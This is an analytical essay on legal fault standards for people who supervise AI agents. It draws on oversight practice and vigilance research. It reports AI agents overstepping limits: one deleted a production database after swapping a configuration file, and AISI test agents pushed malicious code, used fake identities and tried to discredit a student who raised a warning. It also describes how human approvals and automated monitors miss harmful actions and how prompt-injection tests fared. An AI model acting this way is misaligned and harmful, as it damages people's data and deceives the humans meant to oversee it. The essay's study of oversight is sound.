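# What knowledge standard should apply to humans overseeing AI agents

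## Overseers, AI agents and the degrees of fault

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions in software or the physical world, with little or no instruction at each step. Organisations that use AI agents often assign a person, the overseer, to approve, monitor or review the agent's actions, with the power to stop or reverse them. When an agent causes harm under an overseer's supervision, a court, regulator or employer may have to decide whether the overseer is to blame. That decision depends largely on what the overseer knew or ought to have known at the time. The law has several standards for judging this knowledge, which can lead to different conclusions on the same facts.

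In one hypothetical case, an agent tidying a company's cloud storage asks for permission to delete a folder of live customer records, which it identifies by name. The overseer has already approved some sixty harmless requests that afternoon, and she approves this one without reading it. If the law requires that she knew the records would be deleted, she is not at fault, because she didn't know what she was approving. If it requires that she consciously took a risk, the answer depends on whether she realised that an unread request might be dangerous. Under a standard of reasonable care, she would probably be at fault, because the folder's name was on the screen. Under a rule that requires no fault, she would be liable even if she had read the whole request.

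*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes a less clear-cut case from February 2026. Grigorev had asked a coding agent, Claude Code, to remove some duplicate resources from his cloud account. The agent's output showed that it would run "terraform destroy", a command that deletes whatever a particular file lists as existing infrastructure. Grigorev saw the message, thought the plan logical and let it run. He had not noticed that the agent had earlier replaced that file with an older one, which listed the live platform that hosted his online courses. The command deleted the platform, including two and a half years of student work, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it 24 hours later. Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault.

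Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that a December outage at Amazon's cloud business followed changes that engineers had allowed the company's Kiro coding tool to make. Amazon blamed "user error." Everyday words such as "fault" and "error" cover both the person who foresaw the harm and the person who failed to, but the law distinguishes between them.

### The people around an AI agent

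Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no settled definition of an agent. Agents usually plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal). Both affect the overseer's position. An agent that can only read a database cannot delete it, whatever the overseer approves. If an agent follows a fixed procedure, the overseer can check its actions against that procedure.

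The developer is the organisation that builds the AI model or agent. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and assigns its overseers. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, similarly defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", with an exception for personal, non-professional use. The user gives the agent its task, and the overseer may be someone else. For example, a clerk who signs off an agent's payments above a set amount may be checking work that someone in another department requested. In small operations, one person fills several of these roles, as Grigorev did when he was user, deployer and overseer.

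The AI Act also sets out much of what overseers should be able to do with the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must supply such a system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The form must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight article applies from December 2027 to one group of high-risk systems and from August 2028 to the rest. Both articles place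 their duties on organisations, and neither specifies what an overseer must have known to be held responsible for a harm.

Human oversight is real only if it measurably raises the chance that someone catches a harmful action in time. Otherwise it is nominal, even if a person has been assigned to the task. MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, has told organisations not to allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, but a deployer could technically comply by having someone approve every request without checking it. Deployers can tell real oversight from nominal oversight only by measuring it, which is why IMDA advises them to audit human oversight regularly. The results can be poor. In an experiment that Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of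 the time. The post argues for replacing most such human approvals with an automated check.

### From purpose to strict liability

The most widely used vocabulary for degrees of fault in the United States comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. The Code is a template for legislatures and has no legal force. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code's section on fault urges legislatures to replace older terms such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms in their criminal statutes. Many legislatures did so, and England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counted twenty-five states whose provisions on fault show the Code's influence.

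UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* defines the four terms in section 2.02: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability, which the Code calls absolute liability, ranks below them and requires no guilty state of mind. The table applies all five to an overseer who approves an action that destroys customer records.

| Degree of fault | What the prosecutor must prove | An overseer at that degree |
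|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It was the person's conscious object to cause the result | She approves the deletion because she wants to damage her employer |
| Knowledge | The person was aware of the relevant circumstance, or aware that the result was practically certain | She reads that the command will erase live records and approves it to clear her queue |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act | She suspects that the folder is live and approves without checking |
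| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk, and failing to perceive it was a gross deviation from reasonable care | She approves unread, and the danger never occurs to her, though the folder's name was in plain view |
| Strict liability | The person did the prohibited act | She reads and checks everything with care, but a hidden defect sends the command to the wrong folder |

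Recklessness and negligence involve the same kind of risk and differ in whether the person noticed it. The risk must be both substantial and unjustifiable, so an overseer who approves a dangerous command because it is the only way to halt a worse failure may be neither reckless nor negligent. Negligence under the Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, one serious enough for punishment, so an ordinary lapse does not qualify. Lawyers elsewhere call this criminal negligence.

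Under the Code, a higher degree of fault always satisfies a lower one, so a prosecutor who must prove recklessness can do so by proving knowledge. If a statute does not mention fault, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a legislature that wants to cover overseers who simply failed to notice a risk must write negligence into the text. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a fact exists, unless the person actually believes that it does not. This covers much of what courts call wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of confirming what one believes is probably true.

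The Code also sets the fault required for each element of an offence separately: the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result. Grigorev's case shows why this matters, although nobody has suggested that he committed a crime. He knew that the command would destroy something, but by his account he believed it would destroy only the new duplicates, not the live platform. He would therefore meet a rule that required knowledge of the conduct alone, but not one that required knowledge of the circumstances. Recklessness would depend on whether he sensed the danger and went ahead anyway. The case for negligence is that he had already had warnings. The agent had advised him to keep his two projects separate, and earlier that evening, because the file describing his existing infrastructure was missing, the same tool had started to build it again. In his defence, the agent gave a plausible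 reason for the command, and he had not noticed the swap of files that made it dangerous.

He also watched without intervening. An overseer who clicks approve has acted, but under section 2.01 of the Code, one who monitors a running agent and fails to stop it can be liable only if the offence expressly covers omissions or some other law imposes a duty to act. A knowledge standard written for overseers who approve actions may therefore not cover those who only monitor, unless the drafter also creates a duty to act.

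The Code confines strict liability to "violations", its lowest class of offence, and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. New Hampshire has enacted the same arrangement. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* requires one of the four mental states for murder, felonies and misdemeanours, but none for violations.

### Subjective and objective tests

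Purpose and knowledge are subjective standards, which means they depend on what was in the person's mind. Negligence is an objective standard, based on what a reasonable person in the same role would have noticed and done, whatever this person was thinking. The "should have known" standard is also objective, because it treats a person as knowing what reasonable attention would have revealed. Recklessness combines the two, since the prosecutor must prove that the person was aware of the risk and then compare the decision to take it with the conduct of a law-abiding person.

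*Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers from Just Security, points out that prosecutors can prove a state of mind from circumstances, so a subjective test does not depend on the overseer's own word. An overseer who typed "is this the live database?" to a colleague a minute before approving would struggle to deny that the risk had occurred to her. Proof is far harder when the only record is a click.

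The difficulty with an objective test is deciding how much of the overseer's situation the imaginary reasonable person should share. The Code's definition of negligence considers "the circumstances known to him" and the actor's situation, so the reasonable overseer sees the same screen as the real one. It is debatable whether she also has the same long queue and poor training, and the answer can decide the case.

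Legal scholars disagree about whether objective or subjective tests suit AI. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue for objective standards because AI programs have no intentions, so a rule that depends on intention could leave no one responsible for the harm they cause. They accept that subjective tests are justified for people, because such tests protect liberty and an objective rule might frighten people out of innocent or valuable conduct. The US Supreme Court gave that reason in *Counterman v. Colorado* for requiring proof that a person prosecuted for online threats understood that the statements were threatening. A program has no such liberty to protect. The argument is persuasive for the organisations that design and deploy agents, which are Ayres and Balkin's main concern. It is less persuasive for an individual overseer, whose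 state of mind a court can examine and who might refuse the job, or refuse every request, if the penalty for an honest mistake were severe.

### Punishment, damages and discipline

The severity of the penalty depends on who imposes it. Criminal law can take away a person's liberty, so it generally demands proof of both a wrongful act and a guilty mind. Just Security describes strict liability crimes as rare. Overseers can still be prosecuted. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge the company or its engineers. They instead charged the backup driver, who was supposed to be supervising the car but had her attention on a streaming device. She pleaded guilty in 2023.

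Civil law makes whoever is responsible for a loss pay for it. Its usual standard is ordinary negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, which need not be the gross deviation that the Code requires. Employers also commonly pay for what their staff do in the course of their work, so the overseer may never be the defendant. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after the airline's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The ruling did not depend on any individual overseer's state of mind.

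Employers and licensing bodies handle professional discipline, with sanctions ranging from a warning to the loss of a career. They can discipline someone for breaching a written procedure even if no harm followed. The overseer who approved the deletion without reading it could face all three kinds of accountability. Her employer could consistently discipline her for skipping the check and pay for the lost records, even if a prosecutor found no crime. A legislature might sensibly require recklessness for punishment and only ordinary negligence for damages.

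### What a standard should achieve

A knowledge standard is better if it makes harmful actions more likely to be caught and does not blame people for what they could not do. These aims can conflict. Strict liability puts the most pressure on overseers, but under it even an overseer who checked everything is liable for a defect that no check would have revealed. Requiring actual knowledge would protect that overseer, but it would also excuse one who never reads anything.

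Both aims depend partly on evidence. Whether a standard leads overseers to catch more problems depends on how they and their employers respond to it. What an overseer could have done depends on what was on the screen, how long she had and what human attention allows. Section 2.01 of the Code already covers part of this by limiting liability for an omission to acts of which the person was "physically capable". But an overseer with four hundred requests to get through in a shift is physically capable of reading any one of them but may be unable to read them all carefully.

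## How people supervise AI agents in practice

Deployers commonly supervise AI agents in one of several ways. Some have a person approve the agent's requests, which can mean hundreds in a shift. Others let the agent act and have a person check the results later, or have a second AI system check each action first. What an overseer could have known when a harm occurred depends heavily on the arrangement. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where people now work with agents for much of the week. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, though that figure covers all use, not just supervision.

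The table compares the six main arrangements, which deployers often combine.

| Arrangement | What the overseer sees | Time to decide | What she can still reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The proposed command or change | As long as she takes, because the agent waits | Everything, because nothing has happened yet |
| Allowing classes of action in advance | A general rule, not the actions it will later cover | Unlimited when she writes the rule, none when an action runs | The rule itself, for future actions |
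| Watching and interrupting | A running log of actions and stated reasons | Often seconds | Steps the agent has not yet taken |
| Reviewing afterwards | The finished work or a list of changes | Hours or days | Work not yet released, but not a sent payment or an unrecoverable deletion |
| Sampling | A selection of finished cases | Hours or days | Little in the sampled case, but she can correct later ones |
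| Having another AI check first | Mainly the actions that the check stops | As long as she takes, if the agent waits | Only the actions that the check stopped |

Supervision can also begin before the agent starts work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee coding agents. Many drafted a plan with the agent and broke the task into small pieces, partly to have less to check later. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the interviews cannot show how common each habit is.

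### Approving each action

Until August 2026, users by default had to approve Claude Code's commands and file changes before it carried them out. If the overseer refuses a request, the only consequence for her is a delay. However, she sees the text of a command, which may not show what the command will do, as Grigorev found.

Claude Code users approve almost all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic reported 97% in August. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which users who have seen many harmless requests start approving new ones without reading them. The rate alone cannot establish that, because most requests are probably harmless and an attentive overseer would approve those too. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual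 requests. This suggests that people read plans more closely, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they see a danger.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a session, each tester saw one dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Testers blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even early on testers let through about five in six dangerous commands. The testers had less to lose than most overseers because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was comparing them with a product it wanted customers to use. Even so, the results make it hard to treat a click on "approve" as proof that the person knew what they were approving.

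### Allowing actions in advance

Many users reduce permission requests by writing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A rule can be narrow, such as permission to run a program that tidies the layout of code. But 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed any script in a language such as Python. Allowing any script is nearly as permissive as allowing any shell command, because a script can itself issue commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

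Experienced users give agents more freedom. Anthropic studied this in early 2026, in work that The Greek Courier reposted as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 or more sessions. Anthropic saw a "steady accumulation of trust" in the trend, but noted that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product.

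An overseer makes her real decision when she writes such a rule, perhaps weeks before a harmful action. She knows in general what she has allowed, but she is never asked to approve the harmful action itself. A standard based only on what she knew when the action ran would usually excuse her, however careless the rule was. A drafter who wants to cover careless rules has to apply the standard to the writing of the rule as well.

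Sometimes the overseer did not set the agent's limits. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used an agent that another team had configured, and another had left almost all the default settings unchanged, which means the agent's developer had chosen them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of its growing capability. On that view, the agent's developer shares responsibility for how much the overseer can see.

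### Watching and interrupting

An overseer can also let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong, but she usually has little time to do so. In Anthropic's autonomy study, as jc-aiwiki summarises it, the median turn (the work between one user message and the next) lasted 45 seconds. The very longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The agent may finish a short turn before the overseer has read its first few steps, while a long turn requires sustained attention to a log in which almost everything is routine.

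The same study found that users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. This may mean that experienced users had replaced approval with active monitoring. They may also have interrupted more because they approved less, since a user who approves each action can refuse it and has less need to stop the agent midway. The Decoder, however, observed that experienced users "don't intervene much more often" even though they grant much more freedom. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This does not by itself mean that people had stopped paying attention, since a better agent needs fewer corrections.

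In interviews with Dhanorkar and colleagues, most developers said they never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did skimmed it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. The stated reasoning was also unreliable, since an agent could confidently give a wrong explanation of its actions. Some participants found it hard to redirect an agent once it had gone wrong, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. The researchers suspect that people watched so little because they were assigning small, quick tasks. People overseeing longer tasks may watch more closely, or they may watch just as little and miss more.

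Running several agents at once divides attention further. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who usually keeps three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to. When the stakes are higher, as in work that affects other teams, he goes back to reviewing each action. During ordinary work, though, he would often not know what a particular agent was doing.

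### Reviewing the finished work

Review after the fact was the form of supervision that the interviewed developers discussed most. It gives the overseer more time, and in software she can often reject a change before it reaches customers. One developer read and approved every line. Others relied on shortcuts, of which Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four:

- checking the agent's plan and assuming that it had followed the plan
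- treating code as correct if it passed its tests, which the agent had sometimes written
- glancing over the changes and the agent's summary of them
- trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects

The last of these is the most troubling, because the overseer relies on the agent most where she is least able to catch its mistakes. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit", but he lacked the knowledge to judge the code. He had already done what a duty to read would require, but a duty to have competent reviewers might have made a difference.

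The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Agents produce large amounts of code, and people understand code less well when they did not write it. Each correction can also require another review, because an agent may change other parts of the program while fixing one fault. This bears on what a reasonable overseer would do. A court may hesitate to call relying on test results negligent if careful professionals commonly do it, although a common practice can still be careless.

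### Sampling in Utah's prescribing pilots

When there are too many cases for people to review them all, a deployer can have them check a sample. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that Utah had approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin. The pilot has three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

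These stages change what the physician can know and do. At patient 60, she sees the case and can refuse the prescription. At patient 300, she still sees the case, but the patient may already be using the treatment. By patient 5,000, she probably never sees it. If a patient at that stage has a serious reaction that a physician would have foreseen, she would almost never be responsible under a standard of actual knowledge, because the arrangement kept her from knowing.

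Relaxing review after a run of good results is sensible for a low-risk treatment, but a short run gives limited reassurance about rare errors. If one prescription in 200 contained a serious mistake, there would be about a 61% chance (0.995^100) that the first 100 contained none, and about an 8% chance that the first 500 did. Reviewers would also have to recognise the mistake when they saw it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's twelve-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company, not the reviewing physician, "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm resulting from the AI's output.

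An earlier Utah pilot shows how the name on a record can mislead. The pilot uses a system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review its output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead gives the threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. According to an account quoted in Drug Topics (2026), the AI decides alone in the later phases, but a Doctronic physician "will still be listed as the prescriber". A court that took the listed name as evidence of what the physician knew would be wrong about most of those prescriptions. According to the same account, Doctronic has acknowledged that the company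 and its physicians are liable for problems the system creates. That liability is easier to justify for the company than for a physician who never saw the case.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the first five months of results suggested the system's answers generally matched the physicians'. The sample was small, and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. When a reviewer sees the AI's answer first, agreement may also mean that the reviewer went along with the AI, not that the AI was right.

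### Having another AI check first

In the newest arrangement, another AI system does the first check instead of a person. Anthropic began making this "auto mode" the default for Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The agent can usually read files and make edits inside the project without a check. For riskier actions, Anthropic explained in March, a separate model examines the user's messages and the command the agent proposes to run. It does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

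In the experiment with paid testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had blocked only 6 of the 116 it let through, so having people review whatever the check passed would have added very little. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence because users had chosen their own settings and another AI model graded the harm.

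In tests that Anthropic reported in March, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

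OpenAI offers a similar setting, Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and 19.03% when the same model had full access. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards, so these results may no longer hold.

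When an automated check screens an agent's actions, the overseer sees few of them. If the check wrongly passes one, she does not know about it, and she may have had good reason to rely on a system that catches more than people do. The decision most open to criticism may be to rely on the check for that kind of work, which in many organisations is made by the deployer rather than the overseer.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

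Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such failures result largely from how companies design and deploy agents. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can absorb them, and ask for decisions in the middle of a task. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished. These conditions encourage quick, habitual approval, although good oversight needs slow, deliberate judgement.

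Over a longer period, people who delegate work also lose practice in it. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. They add that the decline could reinforce itself. If a developer trains agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents whose plans are easy to skim and hard to question.

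Some parts of this argument have better support than others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue within a session, and the interviews support the claim that developers lose touch with code they did not write. The evidence for long-term loss of skill comes mostly from other kinds of automation, people's own accounts and early research, including a study of brain activity during essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility. Experienced users' higher interruption rate also doesn't fit neatly with a simple story of decline, although it measures how often people stepped in, not whether they did so at the right moments.

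Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise a step in a plan already under way. They accept that better tools would help, but doubt that any interface could make up for exhausting shifts or a reviewer's lack of necessary skills. They want developers to design agents around the overseer's attention, and deployers to provide training, breaks and rotation. If they are right, a standard that applied only to individual overseers would punish them for a weakness that others helped to create.

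### A harm that people caught

One incident from July 2026 seems to count against this pessimism. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

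SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit the student. Human review therefore worked even against active deception, which we would not expect if its decline were inevitable.

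But neither the student nor the maintainer was the agent's overseer. They had not spent the day approving its requests, and they had no stake in its finishing the task. The maintainer had to accept the proposed code before it could enter the project, so there was time to examine it. Open-source maintainers also have good reason to distrust code from strangers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend some of the same conditions, including reviewers who do not benefit from the output they approve, so the case is compatible with their argument. It suggests that a fresh, independent reviewer can catch what a tired one would miss, but one success does not show how often such reviewers fail. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance" and not on a reliable technical barrier.

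AISI's staff learned of the problem on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. They shut down the tests within about an hour, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Nobody had shown the staff these actions before the alert, so they could not have had actual knowledge of them. But AISI had considered and accepted the risk of giving earlier, weaker models open internet access, and it acknowledged that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved.

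## What an attentive overseer can notice

An overseer can look straight at a dangerous request and fail to see the danger. Psychologists have studied such failures since the Second World War, first in radar operators, later in radiologists and baggage screeners, and now in people who supervise AI agents. Their findings matter for a knowledge standard because even conscientious overseers will break a rule that demands more attention than people have.

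### Watching for a long time

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small, regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

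Psychologists call this decline in how well people detect rare signals the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, detection stopped declining within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the drop came in the first 15. The decrement matters most for overseers who watch an agent's running log and have to step in before a harmful action takes effect.

According to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline in vigilance in Mackworth's experiments, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A deployer can therefore build breaks and feedback into a shift instead of only reminding overseers to stay alert.

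Monitoring performance does not always get worse with time. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed some signals throughout. But when another researcher had people monitor three displays at once, detection fell from the first signal. Detection held steady when people had trained for several hundred trials on a task they could learn to do automatically. These results make it hard to justify a single legal limit on how long anyone may watch an agent. Most of the laboratory signals were also simple flashes, tones or movements, and following an agent's log takes more understanding than spotting those.

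### Hits, misses and the decision threshold

Someone who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them apart from everything else, or may need more convincing before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. When an overseer decides whether to block an agent's request, there are four possible outcomes:

- a hit, when she blocks a harmful request
- a miss, when she approves a harmful request
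- a false alarm, when she blocks a harmless request
- a correct rejection, when she approves a harmless request

Her hit rate is the share of harmful requests that she blocks, and her false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that she blocks. Harmful requests look more suspicious to her on average, but the two groups overlap, because a harmless deletion can look alarming and a harmful one can look routine. She blocks any request that seems more suspicious than a certain level, which is her decision threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well she can tell the two groups apart:

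d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, 84.1% has a z of 1, 15.9% has a z of −1 and 2.3% has a z of −2. Someone who is guessing blocks harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, so her d′ is 0.

Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 2 and half the requests she sees are harmful. If she blocks any request that is more likely harmful than not, she has a hit rate of 84.1% and a false alarm rate of 15.9%. She then moves to a job where only 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. If she kept her old threshold, about 95% of the requests she blocked would be harmless, so she starts blocking only requests that look more suspicious. The table shows what happens to 1,000 requests in the new job at each threshold.

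| | Old threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84.1% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 − (−2) = 2 |
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 10 | About 8 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 990 | About 157 | About 23 |

At the higher threshold she misses half the harmful requests instead of about one in six, although she can tell harmful from harmless just as well as before. She is not necessarily being careless, because the change avoids about 134 needless stops in exchange for three or four more misses. That is worthwhile if a missed harm is less than about 40 times as bad as a needless stop. If the agent can delete live customer records, a miss is probably far worse than that, and her threshold is too high. A deployer could tell her this, but would then have to accept the extra interruptions.

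A high catch rate proves little by itself, since an overseer who blocked everything would catch every harmful request. *Beyond detection rate* criticises vigilance research for relying on detection rates alone. The same criticism applies to deployers that test overseers on harmful requests without counting how many harmless ones they block.

Psychologists still disagree about what changes during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate's review shows that people's thresholds for reporting a signal usually rise, so they make fewer false alarms but also report fewer real signals. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity falls too. Critics later replied that when people make almost no false alarms to begin with, a higher threshold can look like lower sensitivity in the statistics. Some recent work points instead to lapses, moments when the person is not attending at all.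 The remedy depends on the cause, because clearer instructions about the consequences of a miss might lower an overseer's threshold but would not help her during a lapse.

### When harm is rare

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they have unlimited time to look. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by varying how often a target appeared in a visual search. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect applies to an overseer who approves each action, even though the agent waits for her answer.

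Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a 14-person hospital practice. During that time, only about 1% of the practice's cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

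These figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a higher threshold may not explain all the extra misses. The settings also differed in more than rarity, because the radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment. But Evans and colleagues would have expected them, if anything, to try harder in the clinic, where they believed every patient was real.

The wider evidence suggests that rarity mainly affects the threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large rise in the threshold when targets were rare (a standardised effect of 1.80), but no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals were not reliably less prone to the effect than novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests that the average may be too high.

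Few of those studies tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, and seriously harmful agent actions may be much rarer than that. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer who is good at catching her agent's frequent mistakes may therefore still miss a mistake it makes once a year.

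Feedback can make matters worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose more when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Overseers probably get a weaker form of this feedback whenever they approve a request and nothing goes wrong.

Many obvious remedies for missing rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven earlier attempts, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one attempt helped people detect more rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In other work, showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at did not help. A rule that made overseers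 wait ten seconds before approving a request might therefore achieve little.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success with a method close to a seeded test, which places a known bad action among real ones. Their participants searched for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a T with 250 ordinary ones, participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. The extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, but they mostly helped people find targets that resembled the extra ones. Seeding an overseer's queue with dangerous deletions might therefore do little to help her notice a leaked password.

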